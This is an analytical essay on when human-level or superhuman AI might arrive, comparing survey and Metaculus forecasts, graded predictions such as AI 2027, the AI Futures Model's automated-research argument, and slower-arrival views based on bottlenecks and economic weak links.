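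Metaculus forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. No system had met the criteria when that month ended, and the median is now September 2027. The median for full general AI moved almost three years later, then more than two years earlier. A cached Longterm Wiki page shows that it was April 2033 in February 2026, so the move back took less than a year.

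LEAP shows less movement because it surveys the same people each time. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because independent methods agree on it. The methods are only partly independent, because the forecasters read the same news and often one another's work. The direction of the shift is still informative, because a forecaster who expects to hold an earlier date next year should adopt it now. A group that keeps moving the same way has therefore probably been reacting too slowly. This is a reason to think the researchers' 2047 estimate is somewhat too late, particularly because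 they gave it in 2023. It doesn't justify extrapolating the shift, which at 13 years per year would soon have put the predicted date for HLMI in the past.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. A single surprise can't refute either forecast, but the result was about 22 times as likely under a 50% forecast as under the superforecasters' forecast. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

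AI researchers made similar mistakes about their own field. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. In December 2024 another wave of the AI Impacts survey drew more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions worth $1 million each, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). LEAP's experts had disagreed widely about whether AI would help to solve one by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger,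 2025).

Famous people who make bold predictions have tended to err the other way, by expecting progress too soon. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. Todd also found company leaders too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

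The AI Digest's 421 respondents did better than either group on tests of AI, though not on everything else. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI scored them:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
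| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions to allow a more systematic test. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded them in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means events moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July.

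The average combines predictions that were too fast with others that were too slow. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, and it predicted a leading AI company's $500 billion valuation about four months too early. But OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. That gap was wider by September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The result also depends on the method. For the February grading, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

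*AI 2027* described a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, about 2.7 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2029, and at 75%, in late 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, which may already be wrong. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later, and they moved their own dates earlier.

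### What these errors imply for 2040

The same measure of pace shows how wrong each group would have to be for its answer about 2040 to change. Metaculus users expect general AI in about four years, so it would arrive by 2040 even with progress at less than a third of the pace they expect. AI researchers expected HLMI about 24 years after the 2023 survey, so progress would have to be 1.4 times as fast as they thought for it to arrive by 2040. LEAP's experts would have to be wrong by a factor of about two.

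Errors that large have been common. AI learned to code in Python at least 2.5 times as fast as researchers expected and, if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, solved a Millennium Prize problem more than fifteen times as fast. In the other direction, even the slower grading of *AI 2027* found progress at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, and a slowdown of that size would not come close to pushing the Metaculus date past 2040. If forecasts of HLMI are as wrong as forecasts of particular tests have been, HLMI by 2040 looks more likely than the 36% chance researchers gave it.

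But that condition may well not hold. People design benchmarks so that they can be scored, and AI developers then work to raise the scores. HLMI depends on the last and most awkward tasks to automate, many of which nobody has turned into a test. Todd also points out that most forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The record supports raising the researchers' figure, but it doesn't show by how much.

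Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about AI over fourteen years. The first AI Impacts survey dates only from 2016, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. AI forecasters don't yet solve the problem, because researchers still have to learn how far AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions carries over to other kinds (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

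Short-range accuracy also hasn't shown whose long-range view is better. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are much weaker evidence of what AI can do outside the tests.

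## The case for arrival before 2030

People who expect a goal engine before 2030 can accept that high test scores don't prove AI could run a company. They think AI has to master only one job first, AI research, because that job is meant to make AI better at everything else. In their scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading company, then learns to judge which experiments are worth running, until the company no longer needs human researchers. The result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates sharply. The systems then do the research needed to gain whatever abilities they still lack, such as continual learning or a feel for customers, and they soon surpass the best experts in every field.

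### A company that automates its own research

The most detailed version of this argument is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company, starting from projections of its computing power and workforce. Human and AI coders set up experiments, which use some of the computing power. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment, and what it learns makes its software more efficient. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so tripling the computing power and doubling the software's efficiency multiplies effective compute by six. More effective compute produces models that are better at coding and research, which the company then uses in the next round of research.

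The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate when it will arrive, the AI Futures Model uses measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The AI Futures Model extends the growth of this horizon until it reaches the estimated length needed for an Automated Coder. It also accounts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with the research.

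The required length is a guess. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether the Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. That is a 1,200-fold range, but if the horizon doubles every four months, the difference moves the date by only about three and a half years. The shape of the curve matters more. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the forecast has the doublings getting faster until the curve shoots upwards. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time instead and kept his other settings, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models brought it back to 2030.

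In the second stage the company gets from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. Code is easy to produce by then, but experiments still need computing power, so the company gains most by choosing better experiments. The estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve is based on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills. That analogy is reasonable, but it is not direct evidence about research taste.

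The third stage is the intelligence explosion, and its speed depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The ratio b measures this. Each time AI doubles the factor by which it speeds up research, the next doubling takes b times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 6 × (1 + b + b² + … + b⁹) months, which is about 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. With Lifland's settings, the median b was 1.2. In 38% of simulations b was below 1, so each doubling was faster than the last, and in 17% it was below 0.7. These figures count only better taste, and growing computing power would make the doublings faster. Lifland's overall estimate in December 2025 was a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three.

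For a goal engine, the weakest part of the model is how it converts skill at AI research into skill at other work, which the authors call "very rough". Kokotajlo is confident in that step mostly because he has watched AI overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He takes seriously that AI still lacks continual learning and the ability to learn from little data, but doubts that it needs either to automate research. A company could instead retrain its models often, pool what all its deployed agents have learned and give each agent a huge store of notes. He expects automated researchers to find proper solutions soon afterwards.

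### How the dates moved in eleven months

The December 2025 model moved the project's forecasts later. With Lifland's settings, the older model behind the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues had put a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the research effort, progress stayed twice as fast forever. A bug had also exaggerated how much early systems would help. Another year came from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from the computing power that experiments need, and the last from revised estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend.

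The forecasts then moved earlier three times in a row.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

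The table understates the change. In April Kokotajlo expected the easier milestone in 2028, and by November he expected the harder one in 2027.

The April change had four causes, according to the AI Futures Project. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had kept up the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that last change moves his forecast about six months earlier.

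By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to see the time horizon as a weak guide, partly because an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. They added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. An uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2 after the excess doubled once and to 3 after it doubled again. They also added a method that extrapolates revenue. Their dates hardly changed, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

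The November update followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which fits METR's central estimate of 1.9 overall, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

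Such a surprise is a reason both to doubt the model and to check the measurement. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR also said that a true figure of 1.3 would not surprise it, and at 1.3 the same arithmetic implies a speed-up from AI of only 1.2.

If the measurement is right, the model's forecast was too cautious. The modelers looked for faults in its settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. In December they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The November evidence concerned that same help, so they may have lowered the estimate too far.

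### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler calculations. These are the dates they got for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
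| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The date from Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, and the February date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

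The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend the same short stretch of recent data, much of it from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but six months is a short period from which to project a trend.

Older methods, which don't depend on events in 2026, give somewhat later dates. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, originally predicted AGI in 2040. With updated figures for computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures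 Project admits that there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

Lifland and colleagues also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the closest match to a world-class goal engine, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a range that covers their differing estimates. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and named 2028 and 2029 as alternatives.

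### Why AI research might resemble mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

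AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI is automating proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians often want a proof only as a means to understanding concepts, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can find out by running the recipe. Much of AI research is therefore a verifiable task, meaning that people can check the result quickly and reliably.

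Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredients already existed. Persistent systems that know every neighbouring field should be good at finding such combinations. But the right combination is easier to pick out in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have needed research taste to choose it from a great many others, each of which would have taken an experiment to test.

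A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a system can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel offers several measures that would apply to any kind of AI: how well it predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it can work out general relativity from writings up to 1700. These would test learning, which a goal engine needs for every new trade, but not whether a system can keep a business going for a year.

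Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on data from outside AI research. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first phase of training than better designs did. Most of the benefit from better data came from improved filtering and artificial data. AI researchers do both without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could too. The finding doesn't cover the later phases of training, in which models learn to carry out long tasks.

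Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be roughly six times as fast as it was then. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI so far.

### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He was long known for arguing that AI would take off slowly, but in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if companies don't slow down.

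Christiano's reasoning is close to the AI Futures Project's. He argues that as companies automate AI development, the amount and quality of research labour grow quickly, and each improvement leads to further ones. He also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with. If he is right, the intelligence explosion doesn't have to wait for robots or years of practice in the outside world. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano might have described a very similar picture in 2016, apart from the timing.

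A one-in-three chance still makes it twice as likely that superintelligence won't arrive within the year. If the chance stayed the same every year, the cumulative chance would be 70% after three years and more than 99% by 2040. But the yearly chance would probably fall, because each year without an explosion would be evidence that automated research is less powerful than he thinks.

### Disagreement among people who expect it soon

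Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. If nobody slows down and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked.

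Mowshowitz complains that METR's report should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. In his view, forecasters who moved their dates sharply in November were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies seriously. He also argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. This is a good reason to spread the probability over several years in any forecast, including those from the six November methods.

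Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then described a limit to them in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research and had no evidence on whether automated researchers would go on to surpass experts in other fields. People who expect a later arrival often accept that AI research will be automated but doubt the second step because they expect a shortage of data from outside AI research, so they have no reason to change their minds in response to the METR report.

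Tadepalli's objection matters more for a goal engine than for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The evidence for rapid progress in coding and AI research is strong, but the claim that this progress will carry over to business, politics and persuasion still rests on arguments like Kokotajlo's and Patel's. The 35–65% forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI therefore has much less support than the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

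### What could still delay it past 2040

If this view is right, an ordinary slowdown would not delay a world-class AI goal engine past 2040. Under the straight-line method, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, about 14 months after the update. At a tenth of the recent pace, the same progress would take until 2038. The goal engine would arrive after 2040 only if people deliberately held AI back, a disaster such as a major war stopped the work, or the trend broke, either because research stalled or because AI mastered research and then failed to improve at much else.

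Deliberate restraint would have to last a long time to prove Shapira's prediction wrong. The AI Futures Project has published a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even if both governments carried out the plan in full, the prediction would still come true, though only just.

Forecasters who expect early arrival still allow a small chance that the trend will break. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050, so his chance of no AGI by 2040 was at least that high. Lifland's chance of no AGI by 2040 was above 10%. Both have since moved their dates earlier, which probably lowers these figures. The chance of a deliberate slowdown, which their November forecast leaves out, would raise them.

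That chance limits how sure anyone can be about 2040. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's 6% and wants to be 90% confident of a goal engine by 2040 can allow only about a 4% chance that restraint or disaster prevents it. Forecasters have little basis for such a precise judgement. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while the political ones mostly didn't.

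## The case for a slower arrival, around 2040 or later

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the idea of an early intelligence explosion seriously but doesn't expect one. He and Kokotajlo discussed it on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel summarized their main disagreement as the chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which he put at about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil himself said "maybe 10–20%" over the next three years. His median for full automation is 2040.

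Full automation is mostly a harder milestone than a goal engine, because machines would have to do every job, including those of the best strategists and managers, and there would have to be enough of them to replace everyone. By then a world-class goal engine should exist, unless separate services did all the work, as Drexler imagines. Erdil's forecast therefore implies roughly even odds or better for Shapira's claim.

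His 2040 median depends partly on an early explosion, which he thinks is unlikely. The median gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040. If the 20% chance of an early explosion accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points, the other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without one. This implies a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and waiting until 2029 won't settle who is right. Someone who trusts them equally today, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, should favour Erdil by 62% to 38% if no explosion has happened by then, and Kokotajlo by 71% to 29% if one has.

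### Software without more chips

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that they make, for example, ten years of progress in six months.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave three reasons to doubt a singularity. A researcher's job is much messier than writing code, experiments need computing power and data that extra thinking can't replace, and many software improvements only work at large scale. Erdil admitted that these arguments "are not very strong" and thought that, if they were wrong, a singularity would be about as likely as not. He put its overall chance within a decade at about 10%, which implies that he gave the arguments about an 80% chance of being right. Giving them even odds would raise the chance of a singularity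 to 25%.

Erdil has since become less confident. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10–20% over three years is about 3.5–7% a year.

### Skills that evolution refined

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist and early AGI forecaster Hans Moravec, is that machines quickly master things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, but struggle with things people find easy. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years but has had hardly any time to refine our ability to do algebra.

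In Erdil and Barnett's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast from early 2025, Erdil used chess to show how this could mislead forecasters. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from ordinary club player to world champion. Human brains differ very little in size, so such a wide range of ability suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Nearly everyone can use a screwdriver or adapt a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution did optimise people for those skills and that they will be harder for machines to match. Erdil thinks most jobs depend on these skills.

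Knowing how to do a task is often not enough to do it. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that the AI model Claude got stuck for 48 hours in Mount Moon, a cave in an old Pokémon game, even though it could have told a human player how to get out. He also warned against equating a job with its best-known task, since travel agents, for example, spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels.

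Tamay Besiroglu, with whom Erdil had just founded a company to automate work, tried to estimate a date from this. He counted about one major new ability every three years over the previous decade: playing complex games, then using language, then advanced reasoning. He suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images and other media as fully as a person does. If those three arrived one at a time at the same rate, they would take about nine years, until 2034. But each earlier ability had also come with roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power, and Besiroglu thought there was room for only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. That is enough for one more ability if each still needs a thousandfold increase, so the other two would have to need less computing power or arrive later.

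This count is rough because it depends on a judgment about what qualifies as a major ability. Some of the evidence from that interview is also out of date. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that would interest a mathematician even slightly, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. But Moravec's paradox would predict fast progress in mathematics, so the result does little to refute his view of other skills. The 15 loss-making companies in Andon Labs' test are more relevant because their models couldn't combine separate skills.

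### The cost of replacing everyone

Erdil's other arguments concern the size of the economy that AI would have to take over. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home. In 2024, customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips, so that spending would have to double between seven and eight times to match those wages.

At one doubling a year, seven doublings take seven years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after 2000. In the forecast he found most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, all seven take 26 years. AI developers' sales showed no sign of such a slowdown by September 2026. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was then about twice the combined rate of Anthropic,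 OpenAI and xAI nine months earlier.

Erdil also estimated that one brain performs 10^15 operations per second. By that measure, Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 4 million people. Matching all 8 billion would take a 2,000-fold increase, or 11 doublings. He doubted that AI would need much less, because its advantage shrinks on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in 2025 AI agents were less than ten times faster at online research.

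Neither calculation is much help in predicting when the first goal engine will exist. A single system that could build a company as well as the best founders would need the computing power of one founder, or perhaps of a few hundred, and the world already had far more than that in 2024.

### Erdil's changing dates and his predictions for 2027

Erdil's median forecast has moved earlier with each update. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, he expected 99% of remote jobs to be automatable in 40 years. Kokotajlo said four years and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, said 13.

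| When Erdil gave the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| Early 2025 | AI could do any job that can be done remotely | About 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Erdil's forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but they have clearly moved earlier. Early in 2025 his colleague Matthew Barnett asked whether such a pattern meant he should make the whole move to an earlier date at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. He has since moved his median earlier twice more. He also acknowledged underestimating AI companies' revenue, which he had expected to reach $30–100 billion a year in about ten years. Anthropic alone reached about $65 billion a year in three years. This record is a reason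 to think 2040 is still somewhat late, though we can't tell from it how late.

He made two testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

The games matter because Besiroglu said in April 2025 that he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released game that nobody had yet written about. Erdil said at the time that AI seemed very far from this. He now expects success within about a year, so his 2040 median should already allow for it, and a failure would change his forecast more than a success. Neither the game prediction nor the laundry prediction can distinguish his view from that of Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and so must expect AI to manage both tasks.

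### Why no laboratory result is the decisive date

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a related view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how slowly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Believers in superintelligence expect it to cure nearly all diseases soon, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but treat this as a starting point for asking whether simulations could replace some trials and whether regulators could work differently.

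They also take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to test for it regularly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work, so he isn't waiting for a particular breakthrough. He reasons that a technology such as electricity affects the economy in stages. It is invented, then turned into products people can use, and then adopted by workplaces that have to reorganise around it. A laboratory result completes only part of the first stage. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, holds that in safety-critical fields adoption lags decades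 behind.

Narayanan applies similar reasoning to AI companies. When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI does, he replied that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He points to software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects the same in most office jobs. People can hand AI the pieces of work they understand well enough to specify, but they keep the work between those pieces, which is essential and hard to specify.

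This is a strong argument about AI that carries out specified tasks, whereas a goal engine needs only the goal and works out the rest itself. Narayanan's software example shows that AI can write nearly all the code without having that ability, but it doesn't show how long the ability will take to develop. He also says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, perhaps because AI starts to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to expect slow effects, but they don't give a date for a goal engine or prove that it can't come early.

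### When 90% of the work takes no time

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If a process takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the process runs ten times as fast. It can't run any faster while those 10 days stay the same, no matter how capable the AI is. More generally, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as before, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

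| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

One reply is that AI will take over the remaining 10% too. If it automated half of the remaining work each year, the limit would rise from 10 to 20 to 40, and would pass 1,000 after seven years. Patel expects something like this, as automated AI research produces systems general enough to learn the remaining jobs.

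The reply works when the remaining work takes skill, such as negotiating with suppliers or choosing which experiment to run, and it will work for physical labour once robots are good and cheap enough. It fails, at least for a while, when the remaining time is spent waiting. Researchers need five years to find out how many patients survive for five years, unless they find a measurement that predicts the answer sooner. The reply also fails when people insist on making a decision themselves. Narayanan wants people to insist on this in AI research, because he thinks human bottlenecks help them stay in control.

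### An economy of weak links

Economists apply the same idea to whole countries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that cheap food and televisions can't replace doctors and teachers, so health care and education take up a growing share of income and hold back growth. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

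How much a weak link matters depends on how well other things can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when tasks are poor substitutes. At an elasticity of one half, Amdahl's law also describes the economy, with each task's share of income replacing its share of time. By Erdil's figures, wages for work that people could do from home make up about 28% of American output. If AI made all that work free and unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 39% (1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.39). That gain would be enormous, but much smaller than many people expect from a machine that can do every desk job.

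The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas, and fitted it to American history. Growth in the model accelerates slowly. In an earlier version, they found that output would be only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than without the acceleration. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

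Forecasters also disagree about how soon machines will take over the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones's fastest scenario annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30%. Output doubles in less than six years at 13% and in under three at 30%. Fitting a model to past automation can't show which forecast is right, because until now people have had to invent a separate machine for each kind of work.

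### The date of the engine and the date of its effects

Barnett's own forecasts put these dates years apart. Early in 2025, he thought AI capable of making the world economy grow by 30% a year was 10 to 15 years away, or less. But he expected the growth itself to take 20 years or slightly longer, because he was only 70–80% sure that such AI would cause it. At 75%, the growth reaches a 50% chance only when the AI has a 67% chance of existing, even if the effect is immediate.

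Physical work can add a further delay. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated research would far surpass human experts, but notes that hardly anyone has worked out how long such AI would need to build a particular technology. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. AI might greatly shorten such a gap, but building and testing the rocket would still take time.

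| Reason to expect a later date | Does it delay the engine? | Does it delay the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks practical skills such as adapting a plan | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research runs short of chips and data | Yes | Yes |
| AI revenue grows more slowly | Only by leaving less money for development | Yes |
| Replacing all workers takes vast computing power | No | Yes |
| Other parts of the economy are weak links | Only if they hold up chips or power | Yes |
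| Organisations and laws change slowly | Only if AI has to learn from being used | Yes |

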